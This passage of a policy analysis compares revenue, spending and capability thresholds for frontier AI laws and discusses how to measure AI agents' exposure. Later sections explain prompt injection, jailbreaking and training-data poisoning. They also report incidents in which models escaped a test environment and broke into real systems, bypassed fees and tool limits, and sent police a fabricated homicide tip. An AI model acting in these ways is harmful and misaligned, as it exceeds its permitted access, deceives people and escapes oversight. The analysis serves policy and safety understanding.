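Exposure depends on everyone who uses the model, including people who pay nothing and people who run a downloaded copy. Only one of the three quantities in the formula, the number of paying users, is directly related to exposure.

### How revenue and use come apart

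A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so a developer with no other income would pass California's $500 million threshold at about 2.1 million subscribers. With a $200 monthly subscription, it would need only about 208,000. A chatbot that is free to everyone could have 100 million users without bringing its developer any closer to the threshold. Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. OpenAI earns some advertising revenue from them, but the amount depends on what advertisers will pay as well as on how many people see the advertisements.

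A price change can also affect revenue and exposure differently. If a developer halves its price and doubles its customers, its revenue stays the same and its exposure doubles. If it raises the price by 20% and loses 10% of its customers, revenue rises by 8% although fewer people use the product.

API customers usually pay for the amount of text a model processes, so their payments track usage more closely than the number of users. That link weakens if prices fall. If the price of a given task halved every year, a developer with steady revenue of $500 million would be doing eight times as much work for its customers after three years, with no change in its legal status. Inflation has a much smaller effect in the opposite direction.

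Downloads of an open-weight model don't by themselves earn the developer any revenue, even if 5,000 companies run the model on their own computers. If those companies instead pay a cloud company to run it, the cloud company may keep all the money, and SB 53 would count that money towards the developer's revenue only if the cloud company were the developer's affiliate.

### The revenue test on named developers

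Anthropic clearly exceeds SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a securities filing that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At about $185 million a day, it now takes in $500 million in less than three days. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone was enough to make it a large frontier developer when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

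The twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue could come from four times as many customers each spending three times as much, so it doesn't mean that twelve times as many people use its models. For a company this size, the threshold shows only that the full duties apply. Exact revenue matters for developers much closer to $500 million.

xAI's revenue total under SB 53 depends on which companies count as its affiliates. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Sales of Grok alone might not have reached $500 million that year. But Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which takes in well over $500 million a year, mostly from advertising. Companies under common control are affiliates, so X's revenue would count towards xAI's total even if the two had not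 merged in March 2025. In February 2026, Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, bought xAI, so the total now also includes income from rocket launches and satellite internet.

If half of Grok's users left, the combined group's revenue would still be far above the threshold. The affiliate rule is useful because without it Musk could have kept the AI developer's reported revenue low by holding the profitable businesses separately. But including affiliates' revenue produces a figure that has very little connection to how many people use Grok.

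Safe Superintelligence is nearly the opposite case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion without selling a product. The company does not appear to have disclosed whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If it has, and its revenue is still small, only SB 53's basic duties apply to it.

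When a laboratory has no customers, its low revenue accurately indicates low exposure among users. The remaining dangers, theft of the model and loss of control during research, don't depend on sales.

Many people use Chinese open-weight models without bringing the developer any income. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of US firms adopting such models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. If Airbnb runs a downloaded copy, a traveller who asks its assistant for help is exposed to Qwen's mistakes, but Alibaba earns nothing from the conversation.

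Alibaba's online shops alone would put its revenue above $500 million. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed it, so the fund's revenue would presumably count too. A Californian official might need the fund's private accounts to decide whether DeepSeek was a large frontier developer.

That question may never arise, because a developer must first pass the compute threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3, its December 2024 model, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a thirtieth of the threshold, so neither the hedge fund's revenue nor the number of American users would have made any difference for V3. DeepSeek may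 have used more compute for later models.

### A test based on spending

A law could instead base its threshold on what a company spends on developing AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work aimed at models with a wide range of intellectual abilities would count, so a carmaker could leave out its research on automatic braking. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and the paper mentions other versions, such as counting only spending on computing.

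Much of their argument is against using training compute as the measure. OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, improved partly by using more compute each time it answered a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers have to decide whether to count work repeated after a crash, failed experiments, and any learning that continues after a model's release. A spending total avoids some of these disputes because the company pays for failed experiments whether or not their compute is counted.

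Their other main reason is that some dangers arise from the company as a whole and can't be found by examining any one of its models. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous together, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does.

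Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it makes a mistake, so US law regulates many banks as institutions, with rules that depend partly on their size. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve them one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers need continuous attention, as banks do, partly because a failure in a widely used system could spread.

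They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would have to revise the threshold less often. They estimate that between five and ten US companies work at the frontier. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let officials concentrate on those few.

Revenue has some of these advantages too. It's a fact about the company, it excludes most small firms, and nobody has to define what counts as a new model to calculate it. Spending is more closely connected to danger because it pays for the research that produces new capabilities. It also comes earlier, since a company can spend billions before its first sale. But spending is no better as a measure of exposure, because two laboratories might each spend $2 billion a year when one has 300 million users and the other has none.

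#### Evasion and proliferation

A company could try to avoid the test by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of a corporate group, for example, and banking regulators look for common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be obvious.

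This answers the subsidiary problem convincingly, but it is less convincing on how costs are classified. Suppose a company spends $1.3 billion on a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers during the day. If its accountants assign 80% of the cost to research, the company has spent $1.04 billion and the law covers it. If they assign 70%, the figure is $910 million and the law doesn't. Both choices could be honest, and an outsider would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

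Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a larger weakness in rules that cover only a handful of rich companies. Such rules might no longer be adequate if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people make biological weapons. They think the rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would continue to present distinctive risks. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about preparing hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure for attacks.

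The concession also applies to revenue thresholds. When a dangerous capability becomes cheap to develop, a small developer can provide it while staying below both the revenue and development-spending thresholds.

### Spending reaches Congress

The first of two related federal proposals kept California's approach. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. It used the state laws' definition of a large frontier developer, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, under the draft, even an ordinary frontier developer would also have needed more than $50 million in revenue, a requirement the state laws did not have.

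That condition would have exempted a laboratory with no sales from every frontier duty in the draft, including the duty to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report such incidents. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, so the laboratory might have had no reporting duty under state law during that time either.

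More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension of state laws, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte and Trahan then took the frontier-safety provisions out of the nearly 300-page draft, revised them, and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and the upper two combine revenue with spending:

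| Tier | Test, counting affiliates | Main duties, each tier adding to the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; have an outside auditor check every year that the company follows its framework |
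| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Have a licensed organisation assess whether the framework and safety practices are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

King compares the audit to a professor's quick check that a student has answered the question, and the licensed assessment to judging whether the student's argument is sound. The assessment takes much more work, so the sponsors reserved it for the top tier.

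A developer's size would affect its routine duties, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the company's revenue. Small frontier developers would also face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules, whereas SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers.

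#### What counts as spending

The bill's definition of AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A company would count a purchase when it pays or owes the money. If it buys $1.2 billion of chips for training and writes off a fifth of the cost each year, its accounts will show an annual expense of $240 million, but under the bill it would count the full $1.2 billion at once.

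Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, the definition covers all kinds of AI. A carmaker that spent $2 billion over three years on self-driving software and $150 million on a language model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer, mainly because of its spending on self-driving software. Spending on answering customers' requests isn't in the definition, so it presumably wouldn't count.

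The definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it includes a company that owns a developer through a holding company, but not one that owns it directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, since direct ownership is the more obvious case, but a company just below a threshold would have a reason to read the definition literally.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

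A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation. The aim would be to "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. The official would therefore have to use revenue and spending to approximate danger. This goes further than the California legislature's stated reason for its revenue test, which was to find developers with enough resources.

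The official couldn't lower any threshold, even though the bill lists improvements in algorithms and hardware among the things to consider. Those improvements let a developer build the same model with less computing and less money. If a dangerous model that cost $1 billion to develop in 2027 cost $200 million in 2030, it might make sense to lower the spending threshold, but that would require another act of Congress. King recommends letting the official move the compute threshold in either direction. The same argument applies to the dollar thresholds.

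#### Requiring both revenue and spending

King also objects that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it had any revenue. It would then fall outside the top tier. If it took in $50 million or less over the three years, it would also fall outside the middle tier and have only the duties of the smallest frontier developer.

The revenue condition seems to add little. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford the paperwork, so the condition isn't needed to spare companies that can't. If it is meant to find companies with many customers, $50 million in revenue over three years is too little to show that, and the bill's duties also apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

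King would put a developer in the top tier if it met either condition. That would include the research company, but also a retailer with $40 billion in annual revenue that had trained one frontier model for $150 million. Dropping the revenue condition would still cover the research company but not the retailer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes that approach. It proposes covering developers that have passed 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The retailer would meet that spending threshold if it spent the whole $150 million on training within a year.

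#### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a co-sponsor wanted a committee to take it up in September. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the July referral, and the House does not appear to have voted on the bill since.

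Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds that voters seem to want action on AI but that the form it will take is still unclear. Anthropic has meanwhile circulated a rival draft that would override some state laws, including SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

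If the FRONTIER Act passed, its thresholds might partly displace the $500 million test. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. Because the clause refers to "new" duties, it is unclear whether it would cover those that the three states already impose.

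### Four developers under three rules

Four hypothetical developers show how the tests differ. Each begins training its first model above 10^26 operations on January 1, 2029, with no earlier AI spending. Their revenue and spending are spread evenly through the year. One is a retailer that has had the same revenue for years, while the other three had none before 2029. The example also assumes that Congress passed the FRONTIER Act early enough for its start-up period to be over, and that a legislature adopted Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test.

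| Developer | California's revenue test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory: no revenue, spends $4 billion a year | Basic duties only, from January 1, 2029 | Covered from January 1, 2029 | Basic duties only, from January 1, 2029 |
| Start-up: takes in $60 million and spends $100 million a month | Basic duties at first; full duties from January 1, 2030 | Covered from January 1, 2029 | Basic duties at first; large-developer duties due by January 30, 2030 |
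| Retailer: takes in $40 billion and spends $150 million on AI a year | Full duties from January 1, 2029 | Not covered | Basic duties only, from January 1, 2029 |
| Open-weight developer: takes in $80 million and spends $400 million a year | Basic duties only, from January 1, 2029 | Not covered | Basic duties at first; large-developer duties due by September 29, 2031 |

The research laboratory's spending reaches $10 billion at the end of June 2031, and its federal status still doesn't change. If it then took in $51 million from selling a product, it would become a large frontier developer. To reach the top tier, it would need about a hundred times that revenue.

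California would give the heavier duties to the retailer because of the revenue from its shops. The FRONTIER Act would eventually give them to the open-weight developer instead, because $400 million a year adds up to $1 billion in 30 months. A yearly threshold of $1 billion would not cover that developer at this rate. None of the three rules would take account of how many people downloaded the developer's model.

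#### How long each rule takes to apply

California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the delay before the full duties apply varies. A developer whose revenue passed $500 million at the end of February 2029 would have the full duties ten months later, while one that passed it in December would have them within a few weeks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's test includes planned spending, so it can apply on the first day of the year. Officials would need to see a company's budget to enforce that part, and a company could budget for $990 million and then spend more. The part of the test based on past spending would cover that company the following January.

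Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would check its totals on the first day of every month and, if it qualified, have 90 days to comply. The start-up in the table reaches $1 billion in spending at the end of October 2029, qualifies on November 1 and must comply by January 30. A developer would have about three to four months to comply after passing the thresholds, whatever the time of year.

Leaving the stricter class would take much longer. If the start-up stopped all AI spending at the end of 2029, its total for the past 36 months would stay at or above $1 billion until April 1, 2032. This delay may be good, because customers could still be using the model it trained. In California, one year with revenue of $500 million or less would end the heavier duties.

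The federal bill would also take effect slowly. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have a year to meet the bill's heaviest duty, counted from the day the government first licensed an assessor with room for clients. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, and ARI's blueprint describes the market for such assessors as not yet healthy, so this duty could begin years after the others.

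### Capability as the alternative

Some critics think a law about dangerous models should not depend on the developer's finances or its spending on computing. Maldonado argues that compute thresholds have no strong technical basis. A developer can shrink a model by distilling it, removing parameters or storing them less precisely, so two models with the same abilities can face different rules. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to write and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. King suggests a smaller change, in which a high score on any one of several official benchmarks would qualify a model as a frontier model even if its training compute was low.

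Of the quantities that lawmakers have considered, test results come closest to measuring what a model could do if misused. Revenue and spending describe the company, which may or may not have built something dangerous. A capability test would also cover a small developer whose model is cheap to build but dangerous, a case for which Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer.

The test is hard to write because researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Some worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive the developer, may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. A law that applied only once there was clear evidence of these properties might miss the period when officials most needed information.

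A definition can also stop covering models that are still dangerous. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2027 might be far behind the most advanced models by 2030 but just as able to help. A fixed standard of danger would still cover it, but would cover more and more models as that ability became common.

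Ball and Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. The public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models, so a rule that discouraged testing could leave everyone worse informed.

A legislature could reduce this problem by using spending to decide which companies must test and the test results to decide what they must do next. A company with a $2 billion research budget would then have to run the tests whatever results it expected. It would still have a reason to choose easy tests, so someone else would need to choose or run at least some of them. ARI's blueprint moves in this direction. It would begin with compute and spending, have government examiners test every covered developer's models, and replace the compute threshold with a capability-based definition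 once officials had a workable definition.

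## What user counts and revenue miss about AI agents

A user count is most informative about an AI agent when one flaw can affect all its users at once. Suppose 5,000 companies let the same agent read web pages and handle their email. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. This can work because the language model receives both the page and its owner's instructions as text, and may treat a command in the page as if the owner had written it. If the agent follows the hidden instruction at one company, it will probably do so at the others, so the number of companies using the agent is a fair guide to how many the attacker could steal from.

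### Failures that many users share

Ball and Ramakrishnan base part of their case for regulating large developers on the risk of attacks on a frontier system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. Besides prompt injection, they worry about jailbreaking, in which a user gets round the model's safeguards, and about malicious text in the training data, which can leave a model behaving normally until a trigger appears after release. They argue that any of these attacks could make systems fail across the economy, even if the model has no innate capacity to cause a catastrophe. A mediocre model that runs payroll for 100,000 firms might not be able to help anyone build a bomb, but someone who hijacked it could stop many people's wages.

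Failures with a shared cause also happen together. If each of 5,000 companies has an independent 1% chance a year of a damaging agent failure, about 50 will have one in a typical year, and the number will rarely be below 35 or above 65. If all 5,000 instead share one flaw, with a 1% chance each year that somebody exploits it everywhere, the expected number is still 50, but on average 99 years in a hundred have no failures and one has 5,000. Banks, insurers and repair firms that could cope with 50 failures might not cope with 5,000 in a week. Multiplying chance, uses and severity gives the same expected harm in both cases. A user count adds the size of the worst year, which the average does not show.

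The argument applies to prompt injection, poisoned training data and faulty updates to a model that many agents run on. It applies less well to jailbreaking, because one attacker may be enough. It doesn't cover errors that only one customer's setup makes possible, such as when the customer has given an agent permission to delete a live database.

Even for a shared flaw, exposure depends only partly on the number of users. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, observes that an agent is more likely to encounter hidden instructions if it reads the open web, and can act on them only if it has tools for acting. Hidden text that hijacks an agent that can only summarise web pages produces a misleading summary, but the same text might empty an account if the agent can also send money. A count of API accounts also leaves out the customers of a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model,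 and the state revenue tests don't cover the firm itself.

### The parts of agent exposure

For a chatbot, exposure is roughly the number of users multiplied by how often each one uses it. An agent needs a longer formula, because one customer can run many agents and each can do many things without another request from a person:

irreversible actions per day = account holders × agents per account × actions per agent per day × share of actions that nobody can undo.

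An action here means one use of a tool. Many actions only read something, such as a calendar or a price list. Others make changes that a person can reverse, such as editing a file that has a backup. A smaller number, such as paying a stranger or emailing a customer, can't be undone.

The table compares two invented products. One is a chatbot without tools, and the other is a service that runs agents for businesses.

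| | Chatbot | Business agents |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents per account | 0 | 50 |
| Actions per agent per day | 0 | 400 |
| Total actions per day | 0 | 40,000,000 |
| Share that nobody can undo | Not applicable | 1% |
| Irreversible actions per day | 0 | 400,000 |

The agent service has 2,000 business users, a fifth of the 10,000 at which the EU presumes high reach. The chatbot would meet that threshold if 1% of its users were businesses established in the EU. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 would catch the agent service, but also every chatbot with 2,000 business users, because no cut-off on the number of businesses can separate products by what each business does with them.

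Revenue tracks exposure slightly better than user counts do if the seller charges per agent. At $5,000 a year per agent, the service would take in $500 million from its 100,000 agents, and a small price rise would make its owner a large frontier developer in California if it had also trained a frontier model. At $360 a year per agent, the service would take in only $36 million, but its agents would take just as many irreversible actions. If customers instead paid a flat fee and each doubled its number of agents, daily irreversible actions would rise to 800,000 while revenue and the number of customers stayed the same.

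An irreversible action can be harmless. If one in 100,000 irreversible actions were seriously wrong, the agent service would cause four serious errors a day, or about 1,460 a year. The chatbot can also cause harm, because people act on what they read, but a person decides whether to send money or take a pill. For some harms, such as political bias, the chatbot creates far more exposure.

### What researchers have measured

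Public data on agents are patchy, and they cover some parts of the formula much better than others.

The share of irreversible actions has the best direct measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's API. Claude, the company's own model, used the context of each call to judge, among other things, how risky it was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent service above would take 320,000 irreversible actions a day instead of 400,000.

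The figure is an average over a particular mix of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. An agent that pays suppliers would have a much higher share of actions that can't be undone. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the actions were real. An order to buy cryptocurrency might have gone to an exchange or to a simulation, and they suspected that many of the most alarming calls came from security tests. To protect privacy, they dropped groups of actions that came from very few customers, so the analysis might miss a dangerous practice at three companies, as might a threshold based on the number of customers.

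Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of calls, but treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The number of actions per agent is harder to measure. The same study looked at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. Half of all turns, meaning the work between a human instruction and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds or less. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat.

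People also delegate more as they get used to the product. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. A count of account holders doesn't reflect these changes or show how many hours each person works with the agent. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

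Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. This limits how much can go wrong in one run, but an agent that a worker restarts 40 times a day can still take 400 steps.

Neither Stein nor Anthropic measures the number of agents per account. Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, so 50 agents that make 400 requests each may look much like one agent that makes 20,000. The customer knows how many agents it runs but has no general duty to tell anyone.

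#### What agents are able to do

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools that AI agents use. Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers publish small programs, called MCP servers, that each give an agent one or more tools. Stein collected 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools from public websites and used Claude to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Human experts agreed with Claude's sorting 81% of the time.

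Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, a 2.4-fold increase in share. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers included the ability to act. The riskier abilities are therefore spreading mostly through tools that put few limits on how an agent uses them.

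These are counts of installations, and an installed tool may never run. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. Each download of a server also counts as one use of every tool on it, so a server with one payment tool and nine reading tools adds mostly to the reading total. Automated systems may reinstall a server each time they start a new virtual machine, which inflates the counts. Tools built into a commercial chatbot are left out. The trend towards action is more credible than the absolute figures, especially since tools from registered companies show it too, with a rise from 21% to 71%.

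Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception, with more action tools than would be expected for such high-stakes work. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products in detail, including their legal terms, autonomy, user controls and safety testing by developers. A regulator could use it to check whether a popular product requests confirmation before it spends money. The index covers widely used products, so it is less useful for assessing an obscure agent that 200 companies have connected to their bank accounts. Its researchers also say that basic questions, such as who is developing the most influential agents and where people are using them, still have no clear answers.

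### Longer tasks for the same users

Exposure can grow without new customers because agents can take on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

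Agents can take many more actions without any increase in the number of users. If 1,000 programmers each give an agent one task a day, and the agent takes 30 actions for every hour of human work it replaces, one-hour tasks need 30,000 actions a day in total and 27-hour tasks need 810,000.

The hours are approximate. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might be much quicker. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in METR's baseline human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people could shift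 the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that size would turn 27 hours into a range of about 12 to 62, and even 12 hours is a large increase from one.

There is a bigger gap between what agents can do and what people let them do. When METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these numbers directly, since a model may need far less time than a person for the same work, but concludes that users were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle. The time horizon is therefore a better guide to how much exposure could grow than to current exposure.

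Longer horizons also mean that agents fail less often per hour of work. If failures occur at a steady rate, a model that completes half of its one-hour tasks fails in 50% of hours, while one that completes half of its 27-hour tasks fails in about 2.5% of them. Programmers who kept giving the second model one-hour tasks would see far fewer failures than before. If they moved up to 27-hour tasks, half the tasks would still fail, and each failure could come after hundreds of actions that nobody had checked. Many failures are harmless, such as code that doesn't run. The outcome depends on how people use the extra ability, which user counts don't measure.

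### Incidents that neither number would have flagged

Some of the best-documented agent failures of 2026 involved no customers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests.

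The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). They were attempting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests with it, had left the environment online.

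Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. The company discovered this in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

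The internal research model had no business users, so even a threshold of one user would have missed it, as the threshold of 10,000 did. The revenue threshold did at least place the right company under California's full duties, but it would have done so whether the tests went well or badly. A laboratory without sales could have run the same exercises with the same faulty connection and been subject only to the basic duties.

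A set of milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee to reach restricted data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The company says the impact was minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

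On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through an online form. The model was working through an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

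The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. If a detective had read it, one action by one agent could have led police to investigate the wrong person. Totals of users, dollars or tool calls would not have flagged that action, because it was a single event. Finding it required someone to search a log. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

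Stein cites cases in which agents in ordinary use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and others in which criminals manipulated them into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. All of these agents had a tool powerful enough to do the damage. The harm to the owner of a deleted database doesn't depend on how many customers the agent's maker has.

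Exposure from freely distributed agent software would be especially hard to measure by user counts or revenue. Suppose a volunteer publishes a free program that turns any language model into an agent that controls the user's computer. Thirty thousand people download it and connect it to models from five companies or to open-weight models at home. The volunteer has no revenue, no user accounts and no frontier model. Each model company receives requests from some of these people, but the requests look like any other API customer's. If a flaw in the program let a web page take control, all 30,000 computers would be exposed to the same attack, but no company would have counted them as a group.

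### What a regulator could count instead

The parts of the formula suggest other things to count. The table shows how the most promising ones do on the three practical tests: timing, measurability and outside checking.

| Unit | Who holds the data | When it becomes known | How easily someone can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The company that runs the agent; the model's provider for calls through its API; the websites and banks that receive them | Soon after each action, but only once the agent is in use | Easy to count; hard to sort by consequence | In part, by sampling logs or comparing them with the recipients' records |
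| Permissions | The company that runs the agent; the maker of the agent product | Before the agent's first action | Easy for narrow tools; hard for a browser or a code runner | Readily for published tools and default settings; otherwise only with access to the customer's system |
| Agents running at once | The company that runs them; sometimes its cloud host | During use | Hard without an agreed definition of one agent | Rarely, because the model's provider may see only separate requests |

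#### Actions

If exposure means how often a hazard can occur, counting actions comes closest to measuring it, but the count depends on how an agent divides its work. An agent that deletes ten files one by one makes ten tool calls, while an agent that writes a short script to delete them all makes only one. If a law set a threshold of a million actions a day, developers could lower their counts by bundling actions without reducing what their agents do.

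Counting only irreversible actions would avoid some of these problems, but a person or a model would have to judge each action. When irreversible actions are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. In the worked example, 39.6 million of the 40 million daily actions are reversible. A classifier that wrongly labelled 1% of those as irreversible would add 396,000 false cases to the 400,000 real ones, almost doubling the count. Two honest companies with slightly different classifiers could report very different totals for the same activity.

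The recipients of an agent's actions can provide a check on its maker's reports that isn't available for chatbots. A bank, for example, knows which payments it received. One of the measures Stein proposes for finance is the share of all transactions that agents carry out. A financial regulator could in principle collect this from banks, but the banks would first have to recognise which transactions came from agents. An agent that clicks through a website made for people can be hard to tell from a person, so some researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers.

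#### Permissions

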